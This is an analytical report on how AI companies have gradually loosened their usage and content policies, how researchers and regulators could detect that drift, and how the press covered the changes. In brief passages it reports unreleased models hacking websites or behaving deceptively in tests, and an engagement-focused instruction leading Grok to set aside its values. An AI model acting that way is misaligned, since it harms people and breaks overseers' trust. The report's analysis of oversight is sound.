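| Correcting over-refusal | After complaints or tests reveal mistakes | Many, including unprofitable ones | Most, at their own pace |
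| Belief in user freedom | After leaders adopt the principle | All lawful content for adults | Those whose leaders hold the belief |
| Political pressure | After elections, orders or threats | Politically disputed ones | Those most exposed to the government |

The explanations make overlapping predictions, and more than one can be true of the same change. The most useful cases are those where the predictions differ. Commercial pressure is a poor explanation if a company loosens a rule on a subject that no customers would pay for. If the subject is profitable but the company's own tests have just shown that the safeguard fails, the change is hard to attribute to better safeguards.

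### Comparing companies before and after an event

A researcher can test these predictions more formally with difference-in-differences, which compares the change at a company exposed to an event with the change at a company that was not.

Suppose a rival launches an erotic mode in January. Company A sells mostly to consumers and could lose them to the rival, while Company B sells mostly to businesses. The researcher sends both companies' models the same 500 requests for adult fiction in December and again in June, and gets these invented refusal rates:

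| | December | June | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 60% | 42% | −18 |
| Company B | 55% | 49% | −6 |
| A's change minus B's | | | −12 |

Company A's refusal rate fell by 18 points after the rival's launch, but Company B's also fell, by 6 points, perhaps because both companies were correcting over-refusal. If A's rate would have fallen as much as B's without the launch, the launch accounts for 12 of the 18 points.

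The conclusion depends mostly on that condition, which the researcher can partly check with earlier tests. If A's refusal rate had also fallen 12 points more than B's in the six months before the launch, A was already loosening faster, and the launch doesn't explain the difference.

The small number of companies is harder to fix. Suppose the researcher finds five comparable companies, of which only A competes with the rival, and A loosened the most. If the launch had no effect and the five were otherwise alike, there would still be a one in five chance that A loosened the most. Getting that chance down to the usual 5% threshold would take 20 companies, and there are far fewer than 20 major chatbot developers. Sending more requests doesn't help, because it measures A's refusal rate more precisely without adding companies to the comparison.

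The companies also watch one another. If B loosened its rules partly because of the same launch, B is a poor comparison, and subtracting its 6 points understates the rival's influence.

The method can fail completely when several shocks happen at once. For example, it could not isolate how the Grok scandal affected OpenAI's plans for erotica, because in the weeks before OpenAI shelved them, it had also started showing advertisements and faced a backlash over its Pentagon deal. Engadget reports that OpenAI was having trouble training models to write erotica after earlier training them to avoid it. The news agency AFP adds, in *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026), that the company was trying to shed what executives called peripheral projects. In the same week, OpenAI shut down its video generator Sora and lost a planned $1 billion investment from Disney, according to The Next Web's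 *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). A before-and-after comparison would attribute the combined effect of all these factors to the Grok scandal.

Comparing subjects within a company helps with some of these problems. OpenAI covers erotica and gore in the same rule, and a shortage of staff or a new chief executive would probably affect both, but a rival's erotic mode should affect only erotica. Suppose A's refusals of gory horror stories fell by 15 points in the same six months, and B's by 6. A's refusals fell only 3 points more for erotica than for gore, and B's fell equally for both. So only 3 of the 12 points are specific to erotica, and the other 9 probably have a different cause.

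### Documents that could show motive

Statistics can show that a company changed its rules after a rival did, but showing motive usually takes documents. The most convincing would be a message the decision-maker wrote before the decision, giving revenue or growth as the reason. A launch proposal with a revenue forecast would also be informative, especially if the company had dropped a safety requirement to keep the forecast achievable. So would the log of an experiment in which the company gave a looser model to some users and checked whether more of them stayed. Outsiders rarely see these documents unless someone leaks them or a lawsuit forces the company to hand them over.

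Meta is the best-documented case, because New Mexico's attorney general obtained internal emails and messages for a lawsuit. According to a report carried by the Philippine broadcaster DZRH, the state alleges that Meta, "driven by Zuckerberg", rejected its safety staff's recommendations and declined to put reasonable limits on sexually exploitative chatbot conversations with children. Storyboard18 reports that in January 2024 Meta's head of child safety policy wrote that romantic characters made for adults but representing minors were "not advisable or defensible". Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* quotes an employee who wrote that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls" but met resistance from the generative AI group's leaders.

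These messages show that people at Meta argued about romantic chatbots long before the August 2025 leak. They are weaker evidence about Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, who wrote none of the disclosed messages. According to a colleague's summary from February 2024, he wanted AI companions to be less restricted than safety staff did, while Engadget reports that he opposed "explicit" conversations with minors. The published extracts also don't establish a commercial motive. Zuckerberg may have wanted more users or thought the safety staff were paternalistic. Meta denies the state's claims, according to IBTimes UK's *Zuckerberg Overruled His Own Safety Experts to Keep 'Romantic' AI Chatbots Online*.

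The evidence of a commercial motive is more direct for xAI, though much of it comes from former employees. The Washington Post's *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* reports that Musk pressed to make Grok more popular and repeatedly championed "user active seconds" in meetings, a measure of how long people spend with the chatbot. According to Knobloch's *Media report*, the newspaper drew on internal documents and about half a dozen former employees. In spring 2025, before launching its sexualized companion, xAI asked staff who trained Grok's replies to sign a waiver committing them to work with obscene content. Staff later trained Grok to take part in sexual conversations, so xAI clearly intended at least some of this behaviour.

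Dodds reports in *Inside Grok's pivot to porn* that former employees blame Grok's scandals over sexualized images directly on Musk's wish to dominate the market for lewd AI. They were in a position to know, but they may also hold grudges against the company. Many technology companies measure how long people use their products, so that measure alone wouldn't prove much. Combined with the waiver and the training, it makes a commercial motive for the sexual chatbot likely. The same combination is weaker evidence that anyone at xAI wanted the images of children, which carelessness could equally explain.

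xAI has also published the findings of an experiment, which Willison (2025) reproduces. After Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025, xAI ran tests on its instructions, including ablations, in which engineers remove parts of a system to see which ones cause a problem. It traced the posts to lines that included "You tell it like it is" and a request to "keep it engaging". xAI concluded that these lines had led Grok to set aside its core values in order to be engaging. That is good evidence of what caused the behaviour, but it doesn't explain why someone wrote the lines. "Keep it engaging" might come from a growth target, or from an engineer who was tired of dull replies.

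Nothing comparable is public for the decisions by OpenAI and Anthropic that matter most here. The public evidence on OpenAI's plans for erotica consists of Altman's remark about temptation and press reports based on unnamed sources. The only public evidence on why Anthropic dropped its ban on targeting voters is the company's own explanation. In Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, a federal district court ruled on the government's motive, not the company's. It found in August 2026 that the government had retaliated against Anthropic, but a divided appeals panel upheld the Pentagon's designation in September.

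## Whether small steps escape scrutiny

A company that wants looser rules can change them all at once or a little in each release. The gradual route may draw less opposition, depending partly on what observers compare each release with.

Suppose outside reviewers test every new version of a company's chatbot and object only if its refusal rate is at least 5 percentage points lower than the previous version's. If every drop is smaller than that, they never object, however far the rate falls in total. A rate that starts at 60% and falls 3 points per release reaches 24% after twelve releases. The reviewers would have objected to the same 36-point drop in a single release, since it is about seven times their threshold.

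The argument doesn't depend on the company intending to avoid scrutiny, because engineers who fix over-refusals a few at a time can produce the same series of numbers as executives who want to avoid controversy.

### Two alarms that add up small changes

The reviewers could catch this decline by comparing every release with a fixed baseline, such as the version on sale in January. They could also keep a cumulative sum, a method that factories have used since the 1950s to detect a machine slowly drifting out of adjustment. After each release they update a running total, S:

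S = max(0, previous S + fall − 1)

The fall is the drop in the refusal rate since the previous release, in percentage points. Subtracting 1 allows for changes too small to matter, and the maximum keeps S from going below zero. The reviewers object when S reaches 8.

| Release | Refusal rate | Fall since previous release | Fall since baseline | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 60% | — | — | 0 |
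| 1 | 57% | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 54% | 3 | 6 (alarm) | 4 |
| 3 | 51% | 3 | 9 (alarm) | 6 |
| 4 | 48% | 3 | 12 (alarm) | 8 (alarm) |

The fixed baseline triggers an alarm at the second release, and the cumulative sum triggers one at the fourth. Reviewers who compare each release only with the previous one see a fall of 3 every time and do nothing.

The cumulative sum is slower here, but it works better when a company tightens before it loosens. Suppose the refusal rate first rises from 60% to 70% and then falls by 3 points per release. After three rounds of loosening, the rate is 61%, still above the original 60%, and the fixed baseline gives no alarm until the fifth round. The earlier tightening doesn't affect S, which reaches 8 at the fourth. But if a company loosens by 1 point per release, S never rises, while the fixed baseline gives an alarm at the fifth release. Both methods use the same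 data, so reviewers may as well run both.

Published rules can drift in the same way. Of the nine uses scored earlier under Anthropic's policy, five became easier between June 2024 and November 2026. The smoke-alarm leaflet and the identical fundraising email apparently became acceptable in September 2025, and the tailored letters and the automated news followed in November 2026. The date for the automated calls is less clear, but neither revision can have loosened the rules on more than three of the nine uses. A reader who reacts only when the rules loosen on four or more uses would have ignored each revision but reacted to the two combined.

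### The price of a sensitive alarm

Reviewers need some threshold because measured refusal rates vary even when the model doesn't change. Suppose this random variation gives each measurement a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The difference between two measurements then has a standard deviation of 1.5 × √2, or about 2.1 points, so an unchanged model's refusal rate will appear to fall by at least 5 points about 1% of the time.

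The reviewers could lower their threshold to 3 to try to catch the 3-point steps. An unchanged model would then cause a false alarm in about 8% of releases, and the reviewers would still miss half of the real 3-point falls. The cumulative sum gives far fewer false alarms because a fall caused by chance usually reverses at the next measurement. An unchanged model would push S to 8 less than once in 10,000 releases. But the reviewers have to wait until the rate has really fallen 12 points.

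A fixed baseline is vulnerable to one unlucky measurement. If reviewers measure the January version 3 points too high, every later version starts 3 points closer to an alarm. They can largely prevent this by testing the January version many times while it is still available. A fixed baseline also keeps giving alarms once the rate has passed the threshold, even if the company changes nothing more, and people start to ignore them. Moving the baseline forward stops the alarms, but reviewers who do this after every alarm are again judging each step separately, only with longer steps. They should therefore also keep publishing the comparison with the original version.

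The commonest nuisance will probably be alarms that are correct but harmless, because the company has only corrected over-refusals.

### Who compares with what

Observers often compare each version only with the last. ConductAtlas (2026) compared copies of OpenAI's usage policy from 29 June and 26 July 2026 and correctly reported no material change. It counted two modified sentences out of 34, and the only visible difference in them is the style of the apostrophes. The unchanged text included OpenAI's changelog, which has a one-line entry for the January 2024 revision. That revision removed the ban on military use, a change that comparing the June and July copies could not flag.

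Companies encourage readers to compare each policy only with the version before it, probably without meaning to. Anthropic links to the previous version at the top of its usage policy, and its yearly announcements summarize what has changed since that version. A reader who wants to see the cumulative change has to follow the links back and compare the versions without help.

### The penny-jar experiments

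The threshold argument assumes that reviewers apply the same standard every time. If reviewers also get used to what they have already accepted, gradual change is even harder to stop. The best-known experiments on this effect are about cheating, and they no longer look reliable.

Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, showed participants 16 photographs of jars that each held about $10 in pennies. Below each photograph was an estimate of the amount in the jar. To approve an estimate, participants had to sign a statement that they honestly believed it was within 10% of the truth. For one group, the estimates were accurate for ten rounds and then jumped to about $14. For the other, they rose by about 40 cents a round and reached $14 in the eleventh round. From then on, both groups saw the same inflated estimates.

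In the first experiment, with 76 people, the gradual group approved 52% of the inflated estimates and the abrupt group 24%. This difference alone doesn't show that the gradual group failed to notice the inflation, because a participant who knew a $14 estimate was wrong could still expect to gain a few cents by approving it. Approval earned 56 cents and carried a one in ten chance of a $5 penalty, an average cost of 50 cents.

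The other three experiments dealt with this problem in different ways. One paid some participants a flat fee whatever they decided, and those participants approved 31% of the inflated estimates after a gradual rise and 16% after a jump. Another paid $1 for every correct judgment, and the approval rates were 19% and 3%. In the remaining experiment, participants later had to guess the amounts themselves. The gradual group guessed $11.14 on average and the abrupt group $10.23, so the gradual group had partly lost track of what $10 looked like, though their average guess was still well below $14.

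In the first experiment, only 3% of the abrupt group approved the first $14 estimate, but 37% approved the sixth. This result fits the theory less neatly, because people can apparently also get used to a large jump rather quickly.

In February 2025, Bazerman wrote that he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study, which did not confirm the original results, and that he no longer stands by the paper's claims. His statement appeared on Many Co-Authors, a site where Gino's co-authors account for the data in their joint papers. He also reported that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four experiments and that he never had the raw data himself.

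*Data Falsificada (Part 4)* (Uri, Joe and Leif, 2023) completed a series that set out evidence of fraud in four other papers Gino co-wrote. Gino denies committing fraud. In 2025 Gino became the first faculty member in Harvard's history to lose tenure, according to GBH (2025), a Boston public broadcaster. FORRT's *Nameless+harmless=blameless*, an entry in an atlas of replications, also records a failed 2025 replication of a different experiment by Gino, Bazerman and a third author. The penny-jar experiments shouldn't count as evidence, because a replication failed and the co-author has no raw data to check, though none of this proves that the penny-jar data were false.

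Even if the results were sound, they would apply only partly to policy review. Participants could not go back to an earlier jar, but a reviewer can reread the June 2024 policy. Each participant also judged alone, while a policy has thousands of potential readers and only one needs to notice a change. The experiments better model a busy editor who skims the release notes every few months without looking anything up.

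The business school UNC Kenan-Flagler describes separate work by its researchers on how people excuse their own small wrongs and then find slightly worse ones easier. If that is right, it applies to the employees who write the rules rather than to the outsiders who check them.

### Known faults at NASA

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied a case of gradual acceptance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Rubber rings sealed the joints between segments of the space shuttle's booster rockets, and the design required that hot gas never damage them. After the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, engineers found that gas had burned about 0.05 inches into one ring. They concluded from tests and calculations that a ring could lose more than that and still seal, and they classed the damage as an acceptable risk.

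Later flights had more damage. In April 1985, a ring in a different joint lost about 0.17 inches and failed to seal, leaving only the backup ring. Engineers found an explanation for that too, and flights continued. In January 1986, on an unusually cold morning, the rings in one joint failed and Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance. In Vaughan's account, managers mostly followed NASA's procedures and did not knowingly risk lives to keep to a schedule. But each time they accepted some damage, they came to consider that damage normal. Pressure to keep flying influenced those judgments without anyone having to break a rule.

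The NASA case differs from the threshold argument because the engineers noticed the damage. Comparison with a fixed baseline in effect raised an alarm in 1981, but the people who received it had the authority to change the standard, and they did. An alarm for AI policies would be just as useless if the company could respond each time by declaring the new level acceptable.

The closest parallel is therefore with the staff who approve releases. OpenAI reportedly responded to GPT-6 Luna's lower scores on replies to teenagers by pointing to a separate classifier that protects minors. The classifier may well be enough, but relying on it resembles NASA's reliance on the backup ring. If OpenAI compares the next model only with GPT-6 Luna, it will be judging that model against the lower scores.

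Vaughan's case applies less well to outside critics, who do not have to meet a launch schedule. It is also a single case, which Vaughan studied because it ended in disaster, and organizations accept many small faults that never hurt anyone. Investigators can trace the cause when a rocket breaks apart, but if a looser rule leads to 10,000 misleading letters, there may be no comparable evidence to examine.

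### Three deleted words about the military

Three cases from OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that coverage of a policy change often doesn't depend on the size of the change, although it should if small changes escape scrutiny.

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy forbade activity with a high risk of physical harm, including "weapons development" and "military and warfare". OpenAI rewrote the policy that day, keeping a ban on harming people and on developing or using weapons but removing "military and warfare". In its changelog, OpenAI wrote only that it had updated the policies "to be clearer and provide more service-specific guidance".

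Reporters noticed the deletion within two days. On 12 January, The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) compared the old wording with the new. A spokesperson told the reporters that OpenAI wanted universal principles that were easy to remember, and declined to say whether the ban on harm covered all military use. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, thought the change left room for OpenAI to support military operations that didn't directly involve weapons. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, said the new policy put more weight on legality than the old one.

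OpenAI then explained more fully that it was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on cybersecurity tools for open source software. Verdict quotes a spokesperson as saying it was unclear whether the old policy would have allowed this. That is a fair reason to add an exception for defensive cybersecurity, but a weak one for deleting the whole ban. By removing the phrase, OpenAI also stopped prohibiting payroll, logistics and intelligence analysis for any army.

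Other outlets soon covered the change. The Decoder's *OpenAI no longer explicitly excludes the use of its AI systems* compared the two texts, and The Independent's article *OpenAI* said the company had quietly softened the ban. In *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You*, Palazzolo wrote for The Information that a seemingly simple edit could have "massive consequences".

The deletion was short and part of a long rewrite with a bland label, but it drew wide coverage within about a week, partly because the deleted phrase fits in a headline and its meaning is obvious. The Intercept was also already watching the clause, and had reported the year before that OpenAI would not say whether it would enforce it. The deletion of a duller clause that no reporter was following might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

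OpenAI did not restore the ban after the coverage. By November 2025 its terms allowed national security work with the company's approval, and in 2026 it agreed to let the Department of War use its system for all lawful purposes. The change since the start of 2024 is very large, and each step was public, which is closer to Vaughan's account than to the threshold argument.

### An erotic mode, a cruelty rule and letters to voters

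OpenAI's plan for an adult mode, by contrast, attracted months of debate even though it never launched. The changes OpenAI did make, the "steamy" story and the move of its erotica rule to the "system" level, drew far less attention. This fits the claim that small steps escape scrutiny, but there are two simpler explanations: OpenAI's chief executive announced the adult mode personally, and few people outside the field know or care what a "system-level" rule is.

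Anthropic's 2026 policy allows a better comparison, because the company announced a trivial change and an important one on the same day. The trivial change banned sustained and needless cruelty to its models. According to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic Says You Can't Be Cruel to Claude Anymore* (2026), users may still express ordinary frustration, criticize the models and test them, and Anthropic enforces the ban mainly through Claude's ability to end abusive conversations, which it has had since August 2025. The important change removed the ban on using personal data to target voters.

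Most headlines were about cruelty to chatbots. CBS News, Shanklin at Engadget and the Chinese site 凤凰网 all led with it, as did The Daily Beast's *AI Giant Bans Users Who Bully Its Chatbot* (Kimmins, 2026) and The A.V. Club's *Anthropic updates policies to outlaw "abusing" its imaginary friends*.

When these reports mentioned elections prominently, they tended to describe the rules as getting stricter. Shanklin's subheading described Anthropic as "tightening" its policy, and Tech Times UK listed election interference among the subjects of additional safeguards. *Anthropic змінює політику використання, щоб заборонити втручання у вибори* (Сизов, 2026), a report on a Ukrainian news site, put a ban on election interference in its headline and called it new, although Anthropic had prohibited disrupting elections since at least June 2024. These three reports would have given readers roughly the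 opposite impression of what happened to honest campaigns, for which the rules loosened.

At least two writers noticed the change, though neither wrote mainly for voters. Cornelißen listed the dropped ban on 9 October, one day after the announcement, and told product teams that the cruelty rule was the least important part for them. Rijo mentioned the end of the targeting ban in the subheading and opening paragraph of an article on 12 November, 35 days after the announcement.

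| Change | Practical effect | How the company presented it | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's military ban deleted, 2024 | Large | A clearer policy | At least five outlets, the first within two days |
| OpenAI's adult mode, 2025–26 | None, as it never launched | A promise by the chief executive | Months of debate |
| Anthropic's ban on cruelty to models, 2026 | Very small | A new rule for extreme cases | At least six headlines |
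| Anthropic's voter-targeting ban dropped, 2026 | Large for campaigns and voters | A refocused section | Two specialist articles, no headline |

In these cases, coverage tracked how vivid a change was rather than how large. A ban on bullying a chatbot is funny and ChatGPT for armies is alarming, but the end of "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data" takes longer to understand. If this pattern is general, a company can avoid attention without taking small steps, by making a large change to a dull clause, particularly when the same document contains something more striking.

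Moving in small steps may still have helped Anthropic. If it had gone straight from the June 2024 text to the November 2026 text, a reporter could have written that it had lifted nearly all its limits on honest political campaigning. Because it made the change in two revisions, comparing either one with the version before it did not support that headline. Both revisions also added restrictions that the press could write about. Two of the 2025 headlines were about the risks of AI agents and "a more dangerous AI landscape".

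Four changes cannot establish a pattern, and these four are a biased sample because a loosening that nobody noticed would have had no coverage and so would not be in the table. The table's coverage counts are also minimums, since other articles surely exist.

### The case for small steps

Changing rules gradually can be the responsible choice. If something goes wrong, a company that has relaxed one rule at a time has a good idea of which rule to restore, while one that relaxed ten at once has to guess. The harm is also likely to be smaller when the company finds it. OpenAI's quick withdrawal of its o4-mini update is an example of this approach working. Anthropic similarly promises to update its usage policy as it learns about risks it did not anticipate.

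Each change also gives critics another opportunity to scrutinize the company. If a company loosens its rules in ten steps, and each step independently has a 20% chance of drawing serious coverage, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. That may be as high as the chance for a single large change. A reporter who looks into the seventh step may well discover the six before it.

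This result depends heavily on its assumptions. If each step has a 2% chance of being noticed, the chance that someone notices at least one of the ten is only 18%. The steps also aren't really independent, since a handful of people do most of the checking, and if none of them follows the subject they will miss all ten. A reporter who catches the seventh step will uncover the rest only if old versions are still available and somebody thinks to check them.

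The argument about learning has stricter requirements: the company has to measure the effects of each step, those effects have to appear before the next step, and the company has to be willing to go back. These conditions hold fairly well for content that a classifier can flag, but poorly for political persuasion, where the harm may be a slightly less informed electorate, which no monitoring system records.

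A company's reversals are the best evidence of which description fits it. A company that is really experimenting should sometimes restore a rule because its own tests went badly, without waiting for a scandal. The o4-mini case is an example, though it concerned an unintended side effect rather than a deliberate loosening. xAI limited sexualized images after public outrage, so that reversal doesn't count. OpenAI has not restored its military ban, and Anthropic has not restored its ban on political advocacy. They may have found no problem, but neither has published a test that would show this.

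### What a systematic test would need

A proper test would start with archived policies rather than news articles, so that it includes changes nobody reported. Two coders who haven't seen the coverage would rate each change on a fixed list of uses, comparing the new policy with both the previous version and the oldest one. Other researchers would then count the articles in a fixed set of outlets that mention the change within, say, 30 days, and note whether each article gets the direction right. Counting every article about the revision would wrongly credit the voter-targeting change with all the stories about cruelty.

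The researchers would also have to record whether the company announced the change, how the company described it, what else was in the same revision, how interesting the subject is to the general public, and how much other news there was that week. Otherwise they might conclude that people overlooked a change because it was small, when they actually overlooked it because the subject was boring.

Small steps escape scrutiny if a series of them draws far less total coverage than a single change that ends in the same place. There are probably too few closely matched cases among the major AI companies to settle this, but social media companies have been revising their content rules for much longer and could supply more.

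An experiment would avoid the shortage of cases. Researchers could remove ten prohibitions from a copy of a real policy and randomly assign people to see the change made in one revision or in five. Each person would decide at every revision whether to object. If 55% of people object to the single change and 40% object at any point in the series, a study with about 170 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The researchers should register their analysis in advance and publish the raw data, given what happened with the penny-jar research.

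Researchers should also give half the people in each group a link to the oldest version of the policy. If people with the link object to the gradual change as often as to the sudden one, a visible link to the original policy would be a simple remedy. If they still object to the gradual change less often, they have got used to it, and showing them the old text will not be enough.

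## Disclosure rules and outside oversight

Anthropic published its latest usage policy 35 days before it took effect in November 2026, and OpenAI published its own 30 days ahead. Customers could therefore compare the new rules with the old ones before the change. But neither company's notice covered anything earlier than the previous version, and the main European and American laws on AI do not require companies to do so.

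### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their users

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 8 October 2026 | 21 October 2026 |
| Took effect | 12 November 2026 | 20 November 2026 |
| Explanation | Blog post that gives reasons | Four-point summary |
| Earlier versions | Link to the previous one | Link to the previous one, and a changelog since 2021 |
| Alerts | Email | Sign-up form |

Anthropic explained its changes more fully than OpenAI did. It linked in its blog post to the report on the misuse behind its new examples, so readers can check whether the evidence supports the rule. OpenAI wrote in its summary that all four of its changes were meant to keep the rules from being overly restrictive and to strengthen protections, a reason general enough to fit almost any loosening or tightening of the rules.

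Anthropic used the word "clarify" for most of its revision and OpenAI used it for two of its four points, but a clarification can also change who is in breach. OpenAI's October 2025 policy barred the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved. The new version bars "building or offering AI tools" that provide others with such advice. Someone who used ChatGPT to write legal advice for a neighbour probably broke the old rule but not the new one. OpenAI's summary doesn't mention professional advice, unless its line about "high-stakes uses" is meant to cover it.

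The changelog also dates its entries inconsistently. OpenAI dated the 2026 entry by publication and the 2025 entry by the day the policy took effect, so readers can't work out the 2025 notice period from the changelog alone. A copy of the 2025 policy on the website of Databricks, a software company, was apparently printed on 3 October that year, which implies at least 26 days' notice.

Help articles leave a weaker record. OpenAI announced the November changes in *We're updating our Usage Policies* (2026), then replaced the article's title and text once the changes took effect. The page showed its age as "22 hours ago" and had no link to the earlier wording. If OpenAI edits the article that defines political campaigning in the same way, a change to the definition could leave no public trace unless an outside collection such as the Platform Governance Archive had saved the page.

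These notices also cover only the contract, so retraining a model or loosening a filter may never trigger one.

### How social media platforms announce changes

In its *Study* (2026), Open Terms Archive tried to classify how platforms announce policy changes. It covered YouTube, Facebook, LinkedIn and TikTok in the United States, mainly between August and December 2025, and sorted updates by how early and through which channel the platform announced them, and by whether users could consent or opt out.

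The study's tables list 14 updates. Seven came with no advance notice, and the study puts five in its best category, 30 days or more of notice. One of those five is misclassified, because YouTube announced on 29 July that it would use machine learning to estimate ages and started on 13 August, 15 days later. Two updates also took effect outside the study period.

The changes to community guidelines are the closest equivalent to changes in an AI content policy. Three of the four had no advance notice: LinkedIn banned political advertisements, Facebook began removing accounts for interacting with violating content, and YouTube took colloidal silver off its list of harmful substances. A small relaxation like YouTube's could escape scrutiny. TikTok gave 30 days' notice of its new guidelines by email, in the app and in a public announcement.

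These numbers don't show how often platforms give notice in general, because the researchers chose varied examples to build their categories. The sample also included no AI companies. OpenAI's and Anthropic's autumn updates would both fall in the best category for timing.

### The EU Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the European Union's main law on online platforms and search engines. Article 14 requires them to explain in plain language how they restrict information that users provide, and to inform users of any significant change. It sets no notice period and doesn't require companies to give reasons for changes or archive old versions. A company that loosened its rules slightly every month could argue that no single change was significant.

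The Digital Services Act predates ChatGPT, and lawyers long disagreed about whether it applied to chatbots. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra duties that come with the designation, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

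It is still unclear how much of ChatGPT the DSA covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the law clearly covers the search function, which has 159.1 million EU users, but not clearly the chat function, because it can write a love story or a campaign letter without searching the web. They compare this with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not its messaging. However, OpenAI must also assess risks from "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function may be one. That seems to me to fit the law's purpose, though a court may disagree.

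Risk assessments are the DSA's best tool here. OpenAI will have to carry one out every year, covering subjects such as elections, minors and mental well-being, and must consider its terms and how it enforces them. The law firm Slaughter and May says OpenAI must also do one before it launches any function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. ChatGPT's adult mode would probably have required one if the chat function is covered, but the switch from refusing the story about two people on a train to writing a tamer version would not have.

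The yearly assessment would cover the combined effect of twelve small relaxations, because it measures the service's current risks. However, OpenAI doesn't have to compare those risks with the risks at a fixed earlier date, so it could report each year that little had changed since the last assessment.

Researchers may be able to make that comparison themselves, because Article 40 lets vetted researchers request internal data to study these risks. Monthly refusal counts by subject since 2024 would clearly show a gradual decline, if OpenAI has kept them. Other researchers' right to publicly accessible data is less useful, since most ChatGPT conversations are private. Anthropic has none of these extra duties, because ChatGPT is the first generative AI service the Commission has designated.

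### The EU code of practice for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act requires developers to document their general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 describes one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

The documentation includes the model's acceptable use policy. Signatories must keep it up to date and retain earlier versions for ten years after the model's release. Regulators could use these versions to reconstruct a long series of small changes, but the code doesn't require anyone to do so. Signatories also don't have to make the documentation public.

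The safety chapter is stricter but covers only severe, large-scale risks. One of them is "harmful manipulation", which includes using persuasion or personalized targeting to distort the beliefs of large populations. OpenAI therefore has to assess a risk close to the one it removed from its own framework in April 2025. Signatories define in advance how much risk they will accept and measure each model against that level. A new model doesn't reset the level, so small increases in risk add up from one release to the next. A company can still change the level, as NASA did with its damaged rings, but it has to record how and why. The code has no comparable requirement for erotica or for an ordinary campaign's letters.

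### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest to requiring companies to justify changes. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and review it at least once a year. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

That duty doesn't extend to usage policies. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident involving dangers such as weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks. Anthropic could drop its ban on targeting voters, or OpenAI could allow explicit fiction, without having to justify the change under SB 53.

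The law's one provision on usage rules requires a developer that releases a new frontier model to publish a report including any general restrictions on the model's use. These reports should give researchers a dated baseline for each major release. But a company that changes its usage policy between releases doesn't have to issue a new report, and even for catastrophic risks, it could make a series of changes that are each too minor to count as "material" and so need no justification.

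### Consumer protection and the FTC's subpoenas

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. On 14 October 2026 it sent Anthropic and OpenAI document demands of more than 50 pages each. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that the agency wants records of security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, and plans to make executives testify. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that an FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas but declined to comment further on the investigation, which began in the summer.

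The investigation followed incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests, so it isn't mainly about content policy. The documents could still show how the companies weigh safeguards against other goals. Outsiders may never see them, because the law generally keeps such material confidential unless it comes out in a court case.

Whether the FTC could challenge gradual loosening as deception depends on what the company has promised. Suppose a company advertises that its chatbot never engages in romantic roleplay with teenagers, then relaxes the model in ten small steps until it does. The FTC would compare the model's current behaviour with the advertisement, so the size of each step wouldn't matter. But if the company had reworded the advertisement to match at every step, the FTC might have no false promise to act on.

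To bring an unfairness case, the agency has to show substantial harm to consumers that they could not reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. It does not have to show that a company broke a promise. The agency can also consider total harm under this test, but the test works badly for harms that are spread thinly. For example, a court could not easily measure what a voter loses by receiving a slightly misleading letter.

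States have similar laws. At least eight sued OpenAI in October 2026, claiming that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults (BNN Bloomberg, *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI*, 2026). The accusations include giving dangerous medical advice (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026). If the states win, companies will have a strong reason to keep their safety claims accurate, either by improving the product or by claiming less.

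### A yearly comparison with a fixed baseline

The most direct remedy is for each company to publish a yearly comparison with a fixed earlier date, based on the same list of uses and the same requests each time. OpenAI's 2026 report, for example, might show that the rules on ordinary erotica had changed slightly since May 2024, while those on past mass attacks had become much stricter. An outside body should choose the list.

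This would take little time or money. If two people each scored 200 uses at 15 minutes per use, the work would take 100 hours in total. Collecting 20 replies to each of 1,000 requests would cost roughly $1,000 to $1,350 at the prices AI Watchman paid to test GPT-5. Change-detection methods such as the cumulative sum could use the same data between reports.

The main objection is that the comparison would make companies that started with lax rules look better. Anthropic's 2024 policy forbade even a leaflet in favour of smoke alarms, so correcting it counts as loosening, while a company that had always allowed everything would show no change. Publishing the current rules next to the changes would largely solve this. The report should also count corrections of over-refusal separately, so they don't look like a decline in standards.

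### Test results before each relaxation

A more demanding proposal would require companies to publish test results before they loosen a rule. Under that proposal, OpenAI would have had to publish how often its age prediction mistook minors for adults before launching adult mode. Before dropping its targeting ban, Anthropic would have had to test whether campaigns could use Claude to send different voters misleading messages.

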